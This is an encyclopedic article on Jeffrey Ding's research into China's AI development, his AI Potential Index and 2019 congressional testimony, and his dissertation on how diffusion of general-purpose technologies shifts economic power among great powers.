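# Jeffrey Ding's research on China's AI and on technology and national power, 2018–2022

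## China's 2017 AI plan and Ding's 2018 report on it

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's artificial intelligence (AI) and how new technologies change the power of states. He studied international relations at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. As a graduate student there, he wrote a report on China's AI strategy (2018) and testified to a US congressional commission (2019). His dissertation on technology and economic power (2021) became the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Since 2018 he has also published ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI.

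Two events drew foreign attention to China's AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who advised on China's AI policy later called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Then in July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Talk of an "AI arms race" between China and the United States spread quickly. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, described it as conventional wisdom that China was close to becoming the world leader.

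Ding came to the subject through an internship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wanted interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalls finding a 500-page book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Few Western analysts had used it. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails grew into the newsletter, which he drew on in his later research.

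Ding usually picked an article he had enjoyed that week, not a representative one, so his newsletter can't show how common an opinion is in China. But a single translated essay is enough to refute the claim that no one there holds it. His March 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, is largely devoted to refuting claims.

### The plan's targets

The State Council set three dates, each with a position for China to reach and a sum for its industry to produce.

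| By | Position sought | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | over RMB 150 billion | over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | over RMB 400 billion | over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion | over RMB 10 trillion |

Ding (2018) points out in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the sums are gross output (sales to final users plus sales to other industries), which some English accounts mistranslated as market size. A trillion renminbi was then about USD 151 billion. The research firm iiMedia expected the industry to reach around RMB 15 billion in 2017. If the State Council worked from a similar estimate, the first target meant tenfold growth in three years.

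Later official figures are well above the targets. CAICT estimated China's AI industry at about RMB 300 billion for 2020, twice the core target, and in 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the core industry at about RMB 500 billion, already above the 2025 target. But Ding had warned in 2018 that the line between "core" and "related" industries was fuzzy. He had to borrow a definition from an earlier government document, which counted basic research, chips, sensors and computer vision as core, but not smart vehicles, wearable devices or robots. The industry could therefore meet a target partly because more activities were counted as core. The figures also don't show whether China had caught up with the most advanced countries.

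### Planning before 2017

Ding organised the report around four beliefs that he considered myths. One was that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. He could cite several earlier measures as evidence against this. In 2016 the State Council listed AI sixth among 69 tasks in its five-year plan for emerging industries. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry, had also joined three other bodies in a three-year AI plan that aimed to create a market worth hundreds of billions of renminbi. They tied it to "Internet Plus", a programme to combine the mobile internet, cloud computing and big data with manufacturing, which premier Li Keqiang had proposed in March 2015, according to ECFR's *The China dream goes digital*. In February 2017 the government added AI to its scientific "megaprojects", a funding scheme that dates from a 2006 national science plan.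 The city of Tianjin announced a USD 5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published the 2017 plan.

Some companies had started even earlier. Megvii and Yitu, two of the leading Chinese facial-recognition firms, were founded in 2011 and 2012, years before AlphaGo played Lee.

Ding also found that Chinese planners were looking abroad. The Obama administration issued the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and Chinese searches for the term jumped. Some analysts thought the 2017 plan borrowed from those reports. Ding considers American influence a reasonable hypothesis and warns of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that others reason as we do. In a later interview, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he added that Western observers wanted a national strategy to catch up with China's, while Chinese strategists had thought they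 were the ones behind.

This is the best documented of his four corrections. Even so, Ding says the 2017 plan made AI an unmistakable national priority.

### Central wishes and local money

The second belief was that China's approach is top-down and monolithic. The 2017 plan worked much like a wish list. The State Council named the technologies and industries it wanted, and ministries, provinces, cities and firms competed to supply them, with their own money and for their own reasons. Within a year, 15 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued AI plans. Provincial and local governments account for more than half of public spending on science and technology, according to research Ding cites, and they build on local strengths. The inland city of Hefei specialised in speech recognition around the company iFlytek and a leading science university. Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters,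 offered start-ups cloud subsidies and tax credits. Beijing wrote its own action plan and in November 2018 set up an academy to carry it out, as *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) records.

The ministries quarrelled over AI policy. The three-year plan of 2016 had given four agencies a mandate over AI. The State Council then put the office for implementing the 2017 plan under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and left the other three out of the plan. By the time the office opened, it involved 15 agencies. In December 2017 the industry ministry published its own three-year AI plan. Ding compares this dispute with the drafting of the 2006 science plan, when scientists and officials disagreed over megaprojects and the argument reached the pages of *Nature*.

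The most unusual instrument was the government guidance fund, which a local government or state-owned company seeds with public money before inviting private investors to join. For 2016 the funds aimed to raise RMB 3.3 trillion, while private venture funds raised RMB 2.2 trillion. Comparing the two figures favours the guidance funds, because theirs is a target rather than money raised. Their investments were shifting towards healthcare and AI, but their known investment in domestic start-ups was only a little over USD 1 billion, and none of the 911 funds had yet sold a stake at a profit. Ding acknowledged that they might need more time. He also reported complaints that large venture capital firms preferred to invest alone and avoid the conditions attached to public money.

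Talent programmes paid scientists to move to China. The Thousand Talents programme chose 1,510 people from 6,200 applicants between 2009 and 2011, and its long-term awards paid RMB 3 million plus an allowance. Several studies found that it still failed to attract the very best scientists. Researchers disliked the pressure for instant results, lacked the domestic connections they needed to advance, and worried about schools for their children. Ding later came across Chinese commentary saying that the programmes also gave young researchers a reason to leave, because they favoured people who had gone abroad over equally good ones who had stayed.

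In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to lead national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice. The press called them the "national team". In the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Ding contrasts this with the older "national champion" model, in which the state practically built a company from the ground up. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were already rich and international, and the government was asking for their help.

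Beijing still had ways to put pressure on technology companies. More than 35 of them had set up Communist Party committees, and regulators had discussed taking 1 per cent stakes that would carry board seats. Ding doubts that officials steer such large firms from day to day, but he mentions a ban on certain video games that badly hurt Tencent's revenue. His evidence shows that the Chinese state and these companies do not act as one, but it is much less informative about how far Beijing could make them serve its purposes if it decided to.

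### Whether China was winning

To test the third belief, that China was winning an AI arms race, Ding built the AI Potential Index, which estimated each country's share of world AI capability. China trailed the United States on it. He also objected to the arms race metaphor because AI has no unit that rivals can count, as they counted missiles in the Cold War and as Britain and France had earlier counted ironclad warships. AI is more like electricity, which nobody would describe as the object of an arms race, and a state gains from AI mainly by using it in factories, logistics and services. Ding complained that people who speak of a race seldom specify the prize.

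Ding's newsletter added evidence from inside the firms. *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019) drew on an essay by Li Guofei, a well-known figure in Chinese investment circles who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li found that Tencent's enormous stock of user data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, so the team behind WeChat's advertising algorithms could not use the WeChat team's data. He also wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on algorithms. Outsiders assumed that the data gave Tencent an advantage. The essay covers only one company, but it bears directly on an argument that foreigners were making from user numbers alone.

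National scorecards also suit the AI industry poorly because its ownership and training cross borders. Naspers, a South African company, owned a third of Tencent. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, hundreds of whom went on to firms such as Baidu and Alibaba.

The military part of the argument is weaker. In 2018 Ding found little material evidence that China was militarising AI, but plenty of rhetoric, including a general's warning that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". He conceded that open sources would miss the most sensitive applications, because armies do not disclose them.

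### Safety and ethics

The fourth belief was that China hardly discusses the safety and ethics of AI. Ding's own counts seem at first to support it. Andrew Ng of Baidu, who soon left the company, was the only one of more than 150 attendees from a Chinese institution at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, which produced a widely cited set of principles. The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the conference, had funded 37 safety researchers, none of them in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong.

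Ding contrasted these counts with the Tencent and CAICT book, published in November 2017 and later in English as Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*. One chapter discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said society should embrace AI and not worry excessively, while another jurist wanted scholars to address the legal problems in advance. The State Council had promised initial AI laws and ethical norms by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030.

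The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because the counts measure only attendance at Western meetings and signatures on Western letters. They show that Chinese researchers were largely absent from an international conversation, which may be due as much to a lack of invitations and to language barriers as to indifference. The book shows that researchers were discussing the subject within China. Written by a company and a state think tank, it is also a bid for influence, and it recommends leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to seize the "strategic high ground".

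Later translations strengthened the case. Ding devoted a whole issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, to an essay on the risks of superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou Zhihua, who heads a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University, argued in the China Computer Federation's journal that researchers should stay away from "strong AI" even if it is possible. Ding still thought censorship limited the debate. Chinese writers could discuss companies' leaks of personal data, but not the ethics of using facial recognition against ethnic minorities. When Chinese bodies published AI principles in 2019, he remarked that such statements do not constrain anyone until somebody enforces them.

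Some enforcement has followed. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required security assessments for public generative-AI services that could sway opinion, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, cover AI ethics and risk monitoring. CAICT has launched its first batch of AI safety and security assessments for 2026, according to a headline Ding shared in *ChinAI Newsletter*.

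### What Ding revised in 2019

In August 2019 Ding criticized his own report, telling the Future of Life Institute that he had read too much central government rhetoric and paid too little attention to local governments and less famous firms such as iFlytek. The report had this focus even though he had set out to refute the top-down picture of China's AI development.

In October he gave a talk in London, *Re-deciphering China's AI Dream*, based mainly on more than 70 issues of the newsletter, according to the event notice. He described two errors of abstraction and said he had made them too. One, the AI abstraction problem, is treating "AI" as one thing. His example was a US Commerce Department list of sensitive technologies, which put AI, robotics and advanced surveillance in separate categories although each overlaps the others. Statements about who leads can have the same problem, since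 a Chinese firm may be ahead in processing Chinese text but behind in processing English. He proposed specifying both the field of application and the layer of the industry, from basic software up to finished products.

The other error is to treat "China" as one actor. Ding gave the example of Lenovo, a Chinese company that had sided with the American firm Qualcomm in a vote on a 5G standard. News of the vote caused an outcry in China, and Lenovo had to deny publicly that it had opposed Huawei, another Chinese company. Ding admitted that his own title made the same mistake, but declined to apologise for it because the phrase "China's AI dream" got people to read the report.

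Ding was more critical of the index. In the talk, as transcribed by Wiblin and Harris, he called its result "not a good approximation". Some colleagues at the Oxford centre had questioned whether to publish the index.

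## Measuring China against the United States: the 2018 index and the 2019 testimony

Ding built the AI Potential Index from four inputs to AI capability, which he called drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he looked for proxies with existing data for both China and the United States. He converted each country's figures into shares of the world total, averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A country in complete control of AI would score 100.

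| Driver | Proxy (per cent of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| Hardware | Financing of firms making reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
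| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |

The scores follow from the driver averages:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

China thus had about half of America's capability and led only in data.

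### How firm the scores are

Some people thought the lead in data would be enough. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, called data the "primary means of production" and expected it to outweigh whatever China lacked. Ding used the index to work out how much data would have to count for Lu to be right. If data has weight w and each of the other drivers has weight 1, the two countries draw level when

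20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

which gives a w of about 5.2. Ding's published answer was "over four times". He had multiplied the data driver by a factor x and divided the other three by the same x, which gave him an x of about 2.29, and he reasoned that both changes were more than twofold. But the relative weight is x squared, or about 5.2, so his answer is true and a little too kind to Lu. At that weight data would make up nearly two-thirds of the index.

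Equal weights are only a convention. A survey that Ding cites asked AI experts how much progress depends on each input, and their answers varied widely. Averaging also treats the drivers as substitutes for one another, so a country with all the world's data but no chips, researchers or companies would still score 25.

The choice of proxies matters about as much as the weights. China's share of start-up funding rose from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. If Ding had used only the 2017 figure for the commercial driver, the scores would have been about 23 for China and 32 for the United States. With only the 2012–2016 investment figure, they would have been 12 and 33. That investment figure is doubtful because one source put investment in Chinese AI firms at USD 2.6 billion and another, over an unclear period, at USD 9.6 billion.

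The scores are just as sensitive to the choice of hardware measure. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 168. Replacing the chip figures with those shares gives China a score of about 24 and the United States about 29. Ding had a reason to leave supercomputers out, since traditional ones might matter little for AI. But his chip figures do not single out graphics processors (GPUs) either, even though he considered them the best chips for training AI and thought China particularly dependent on foreign suppliers for them. The United States stays ahead under each of these substitutions, but the claim that China had "about half" its capability is much less secure.

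Ding measured the data driver with a single proxy, the number of mobile users, because he found no American figure to match a Chinese estimate that China would hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020. The American total, 416.7 million, exceeds the country's population, so it must be a count of subscriptions. The two countries' shares also imply different world totals, about 7.0 billion from China's and 7.6 billion from America's. With the larger total, China's share would be around 18 per cent, which would not change its rounded score.

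A bigger problem is that subscriptions are a poor measure of useful data. They leave out what the data records, how clean it is and whether it can be combined. Departments at Tencent, for example, hoarded user data and could not combine it. Subscriptions also leave out the foreign users of American companies. Ding named data quality and the pooling of data across borders as refinements for a later version of the index, but the measure he presented in Washington the following year was not an index.

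### Dividing up "AI"

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Ding testified before it on 7 June 2019, in a session on AI, new materials and energy. One of the co-chairs, Thea Lee, opened by calling China's efforts to dominate these technologies a "significant threat". Ding's statement and the questions that followed are in the Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019).

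Ding told the commissioners that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI, and that much of the research suggesting otherwise suffered from the AI abstraction problem, in which "AI" could mean anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms. His example was a 2018 white paper in which a House subcommittee warned that China's growing investment in AI threatened American leadership, but cited only China's spending on all research and development as evidence. To avoid this error, he divided national AI capability in three ways.

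Ding compared the two countries partly by inputs and outputs. China led in the number of AI patent filings and papers, so he looked for signs of quality. Only 4 per cent of patent applications first filed in China were then filed in another jurisdiction, against 32 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for Japan. Chinese subsidies for patenting had inflated the count by more than 20 per cent, according to an econometric study he cited. In 2016 researchers cited Chinese AI papers 15 per cent less than the world average and American ones 83 per cent more. Foreign patent filings also reflect where companies expect to sell, however, and a Chinese firm with a huge home market has less reason to file abroad.

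Ding separated AI practitioners, who can apply existing software packages, from experts, who often have advanced degrees and more patents and publications. China came second in practitioners, with 39,200 to America's 78,700. By a narrower count of experts, China had 2 per cent of the world total and the United States had 41 per cent. The index's input for "AI experts" was the practitioner figures. If the narrower count replaces them, China's score becomes about 16 and America's about 34.

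Ding compared research spending by companies because the two governments' budgets were similar in size (China's industry ministry planned USD 950 million a year, and Washington had spent USD 1.1 billion in 2015, not counting classified work). Of the 20 software and computer-services companies with the largest research budgets, twelve were American and three Chinese. But these budgets covered all research, not only AI. Ding had just criticised the House subcommittee for using general research spending as a measure of AI, and his own comparison has a milder form of the same problem.

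He also divided AI into three layers: the foundation of shared software and platforms, the technologies built on it, and the finished applications. China was doing well in start-ups and products such as smart speakers, which most observers looked at. In the foundation layer, 66 per cent of the world's open-source AI software had its main developers in the United States and 13 per cent in China, according to a Chinese government white paper whose contributors included Baidu and Huawei. A company that maintains such software can attract talent and shape technical standards.

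Ding last compared the two countries by subdomain. China led in facial recognition, with 900 patents in 2017 against fewer than 150 in the United States, and its companies were closer to the users whose speech and writing they had to process. Ding gave the United States a "decisive advantage" in many business applications, which he attributed to corporate culture and more standardised data, and a sizeable lead in self-driving vehicles. For military uses, he relied on an unpublished dissertation by Jon Schmid. Schmid had searched the abstracts of military patents from 2003 to 2015 for "autonomous" or "unmanned" and found over 700 in the United States and fewer than 100 in China. These are raw counts, which Ding had treated with suspicion a few pages earlier.

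His spoken remarks on business applications match the written text. In its web summary of the hearing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reverses his point, crediting him with highlighting China's "comparative success in adopting business applications of AI".

### What Ding recommended

Ding thought keeping the status quo was a defensible policy, because the United States was ahead and industrial policy often backfires. He argued that even funding science education could do harm, citing Michael Teitelbaum's history of earlier drives to train more scientists. Those drives left many scientists unable to find careers and discouraged younger people from entering the field.

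If Congress did want to act, Ding's three suggestions included reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers from 1972 to 1995 on subjects such as the technological capabilities of the Soviet Union and Japan. He also suggested helping start-ups cross the "valley of death" between a promising idea and a product that sells. Neurala, an American drone start-up, had failed to get money from the US military and then taken it from a firm backed by the Chinese state. The US government was scrutinising such investments, and Ding wanted it to offer start-ups an alternative, such as a loan office in the Defense Department.

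The third suggestion was to pay more attention to accidents. As the software in weapons and cybersecurity systems grows more complex, Ding wrote, the United States should guard against losing control of that software as well as losing its lead. He wanted war games, intelligence assessments and the government's four-yearly reviews to cover this risk.

### The commissioners' objections

The other two witnesses on the panel were Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, and Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. James Talent, a former senator, pointed out that Ding put the United States far ahead of the rest of the world in military AI while Kania described rapid Chinese progress. Both replied that they did not necessarily disagree. Kania said that much Chinese military research is secret and doesn't show up readily in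 patents or papers. Ding agreed that patents were an imperfect indicator but argued that suppliers often patent the components of secret systems. His figures also stopped in 2015, the year China began the military reforms Kania was describing.

Roy Kamphausen asked whether Ding was engaged in "special pleading" for the West, and how Chinese scholars responded to his arguments. Ding answered that he had taken much of his evidence from them and that they tended to play down China's strengths. That answer is only partly convincing, because people who want more support for their field have a motive to stress how far behind it is. The white paper on open-source software, for example, called the field an area that China "must" fight for.

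Ding then raised two objections to his own argument. First, new kinds of chip might give latecomers an opening, as earlier changes in chip design had. Second, he might have paid too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, since China might adopt American inventions faster than Americans did. He still expected the United States to do better, partly because preventing accidents would preserve public trust. Two years later he made diffusion the subject of his dissertation.

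Michael Wessel worried about data theft. Ding agreed that security mattered but questioned how long China's advantage in data would last. He said Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had simulated millions of miles of driving, and if simulated data became more important, computing power could make up for a smaller population. He added that American universities often worked with Chinese health data through partnerships. Wessel asked whether they could use it free of Chinese government control, and Ding conceded that they could not.

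Jeffrey Fiedler said that the US government had misjudged how quickly China could modernise its armed forces. This was a fair warning about any measure of current capability. The panel ended before Ding responded.

Toner's views were closest to Ding's. The two had written "Beyond the AI Arms Race" with Remco Zwetsloot for *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018, about the dangers of treating AI as a zero-sum contest. She discounted the importance of data more than he did, because an AI system learns only from data relevant to its task, and she was less content with the status quo. She called the failure to let in more foreign researchers a "self-inflicted wound" and wanted more federal money for basic research, though Ding had warned that such help could go wrong.

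Kania disagreed with Ding mainly about the time frame. She accepted that China had serious weaknesses in core technologies but thought that it could have a major talent advantage in 10 or 20 years and that its army might eventually surpass America's. Toner told the commissioners that Ding had studied China's current capabilities, while Kania had studied its ambitions.

### What Washington did

In its annual report, published that November, the Commission warned of "rapid changes in military capabilities" and stressed that Chinese strategists saw AI as a "breakout technology" for exploiting American vulnerabilities (TechNode, 2019). It was also concerned about military-civil fusion, Beijing's effort to turn civilian research to military use. These themes are much closer to Kania's testimony than to Ding's.

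The status quo ended in 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China and Congress passed large subsidies for making chips at home. Congress did not bring back the Office of Technology Assessment in the years after the hearing, although the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had opened a technology-assessment team in January 2019. The Defense Department did create something like the proposed defence loan office, setting up an Office of Strategic Capital in 2022, and Congress later gave it the power to lend. On accidents, the Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, but this was a civilian body with a different job from the military and intelligence reviews Ding had in mind. Other people were also pressing for all of these measures, and nothing ties them to his testimony in particular.

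### The same measures in 2025 and 2026

Ding took his citation figures from the 2018 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. In the 2025 edition, China had the largest share of the world's AI publications (23.2 per cent) and citations (22.6 per cent) in 2023. American institutions still produced more of the hundred most-cited papers, so China's deficit in quality had moved from the average paper to the best ones.

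Talent has shifted in the direction Kania expected. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Funding has shifted towards the United States, so the funding proxy that favoured China in 2017 would now count heavily against it. According to the 2025 AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was USD 109 billion in the United States and USD 9 billion in China.

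In 2018 Ding could not compare the models themselves, because there were no general-purpose systems yet. By the AI Index's count, American institutions released 40 notable models in 2024 and Chinese institutions released 15. But on a popular site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The real gap may be wider, because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

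Those Chinese models are also the best open-weight models in the world, which anyone can download and run. In 2019 Ding had called open-source software a notable weakness of China's, but the software used to build models is separate from the models themselves. Developers in both countries still build most of their models with PyTorch, a software library that came out of Facebook and that Toner had cited as an American strength.

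Chips remain China's main constraint. Chinese companies have bought the chips they are allowed to buy, smuggled others, and rented computing power in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

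In 2019 Talent worried that China would let Americans develop the technology and then take it. Toner replied that AI was unlike a formula for rocket fuel, which a researcher could carry home and use at once. Since then distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has made copying much easier. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes a US official who says Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

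## The 2021 dissertation: how technologies that spread widely shift economic power

Ding's Oxford dissertation develops the point about diffusion that he had raised with the Commission. In a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he says he began studying past industrial revolutions for lessons about great-power competition in AI.

In his dissertation, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), Ding asks how a burst of new technology brings about a power transition, when one great power replaces another as the leading economy. He judges leadership mainly by productivity, or how much an economy produces with its labour and capital, because productivity determines long-run growth, which funds armies and political influence. He considers only countries large enough to be great powers. This rules out Australia, which had the world's highest output per hour of work before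 the First World War but only 4 per cent of America's population in 1870.

### The usual explanation

International relations scholars had long connected new technology with the rise of new powers, but few had studied how one leads to the other. Most of those who had, including Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson, relied on leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. They reasoned from the product life cycle, in which a firm that invents something can charge monopoly prices until its competitors copy it, and applied the same idea to countries. On this account, Britain rose through cotton and steam, and then the United States and Germany overtook it through chemicals, electricity and steel.

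Thompson had some evidence for the theory. He showed that the growth of the leading economies rose and fell with their output in leading sectors, such as civilian jet airframes between 1950 and 1990. Ding objects that such studies don't explain why the two move together. The reason might simply be that a productive economy has more money to invest in new industries.

### From breakthrough to productivity lead

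Ding's alternative starts from the economic concept of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, is used across most of the economy and prompts complementary inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and its history shows why the economic gains take so long to arrive.

The first dynamos practical for industry appeared in the 1870s. Engineers then had to develop steam turbines and large power stations to supply cheap current. At first, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved them little. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American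 factories, and that their share took about two more decades to reach half. The boost to manufacturing productivity came about five decades after the dynamo.

In Ding's theory, countries diverge economically during this long delay. No country can keep a monopoly on something as basic as electricity, so all the great powers get access to it. But they differ in how widely they adopt it, and modest gains in many industries add up to a lead for the whole economy. He compares this to a marathon, and the leading-sector contest to a sprint. Earlier economic research supports his emphasis on adoption, finding that imitation explains more of the differences in long-term growth among advanced economies than innovation does.

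| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, after decades of adaptation |
| Source of advantage | Inventing first and taking the monopoly profits | Adopting more widely than rivals |
| Where growth occurs | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |
| Institutions that help most | Basic research and the training of top scientists | The training of large numbers of ordinary engineers |

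### Why engineers matter most

Ding argues that some countries are better at diffusion than others because of their skill infrastructure, the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. Diffusion requires many such engineers because every factory that adopts the technology needs someone who can adapt it to local machines and materials.

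He illustrates this with chemistry. Germany had outstanding chemists, but the United States was the first to establish chemical engineering as a discipline. A chemist might discover a new dye, but a chemical engineer can carry methods from one industry to another, having learned operations such as distillation and filtration that are used in dye works, oil refineries and many other plants.

Ding accepts that other institutions matter, including the standards bodies that help firms coordinate. He gives priority to skills because these other institutions all depend on trained people. The argument is reasonable, but this dependence makes the effect of skills hard to isolate, since a country with many good engineers will probably have good standards bodies too.

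The argument also risks being circular. In a journal roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding concedes that he does not specify what separates effective skill infrastructure from ineffective. He replies that its form has changed over time, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, while its function has stayed the same. But without a specification, a historian who knows which country won can easily find that its training was the effective kind.

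### How Ding tested the theories

Ding compared the two theories in three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain rose to economic leadership, and in the second, the United States overtook it. Leading-sector theorists often cite these two cases as evidence, so details that did not fit would be especially damaging to their theory. In the third, the information revolution of the late twentieth century, Japan was expected to overtake the United States but did not, even though it excelled in the new industries.

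The failed case matters because a theory is weakened when all its causes are present but the effect does not follow. In each case, Ding examined when the gains arrived, whether the winner led in inventing or in adopting technology, and how many industries contributed to growth.

He considered two other explanations. One is that foreign threats push states to modernise. The other, known as "varieties of capitalism", is that liberal market economies are good at radical innovation, while coordinated ones such as Germany and Japan are better at gradual improvement. Ding thinks both explanations treat all technologies alike. The second also does not easily explain the American case, because Britain and the United States are both liberal market economies.

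### How the United States overtook Britain

Germany's dye industry is the best example for leading-sector theory. In 1913 Germany produced over 85 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, and its companies had the laboratories and chemists to stay ahead. Germany also exported more electrical goods than any other country. If dominating new industries were enough, Germany would have become the most productive great power.

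Germany did not catch up with Britain in productivity, the measure Ding prefers. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry estimates that German output per worker rose from about 60 per cent of the British level in 1871 to about 76 per cent in 1911, while American output per worker rose from about 90 per cent to 118 per cent. In the abstract of his dissertation, Ding refers to "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain", and Germany did pass Britain in total industrial output. In the abstract of a 2024 article on the same three cases, which appears on his *Research* page, he mentions only the United States.

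The dye industry was too narrow to lift the whole economy. Chemical methods eventually spread to many other industries, but according to Ding they had not spread far enough before the First World War to affect the balance of economic power.

He instead credits the machine tool, a powered machine such as a lathe or milling machine that cuts metal to an exact shape. With good machine tools, a factory could make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American armouries developed this method for muskets in the first half of the nineteenth century. Mechanics then applied it to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, since the machines that cut gun parts could also cut gears.

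By Ding's figures, the United States had about 95,000 potential users of machine tools in 1850 and almost 1.5 million in 1910, a nearly sixteenfold increase while the population grew fourfold. The figures show how large the market for machine tools had become, but they are weaker evidence of actual use because they count potential users. They also cover only the United States, and the theory requires that Americans adopted machine tools more widely than their rivals did.

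Britain fell behind even though its engineers had invented many of the early machine tools. The Americans were better at training large numbers of mechanical engineers. From 1862 Congress gave land to the states to fund colleges that taught engineering alongside agriculture. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, helped spread standard methods. British industry still relied heavily on apprenticeships, which taught the methods of a particular workshop.

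Electricity fits this case less well. Ding uses it to contrast Germany, the leading exporter of electrical goods, with the United States, which was better at training electrical engineers and used electricity in more industries. But with a lag of five decades from the 1870s, the productivity gains would have come in the 1920s, when the United States had already overtaken Britain. Electricity can help explain why the American lead grew, but the theory depends on machine tools to explain why the United States overtook Britain in the first place.

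### Britain's rise and Japan's challenge

Cotton has the same role in the British case as dyes have in the German one. It was Britain's most prominent industry and made up nearly half of the country's exports in the 1830s. Ding argues that iron machinery was more important because it spread into many industries, and that Britain had more of the mechanics who could build and maintain it. France had better schools for elite engineers, such as the École Polytechnique, which opened in 1794, but they produced too few top graduates to mechanise an economy.

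The timing of Britain's industrial lead partly supports Ding. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated manufacturing output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. Britain's figure was 10 in 1750, 16 in 1800, 25 in 1830 and 64 in 1860, while France's was 9, 9, 12 and 20 in the same years. Most of Britain's lead over France therefore developed after 1830, decades after the famous inventions in cotton spinning. But Britain was already well ahead by 1800, earlier than a theory of long delays would suggest.

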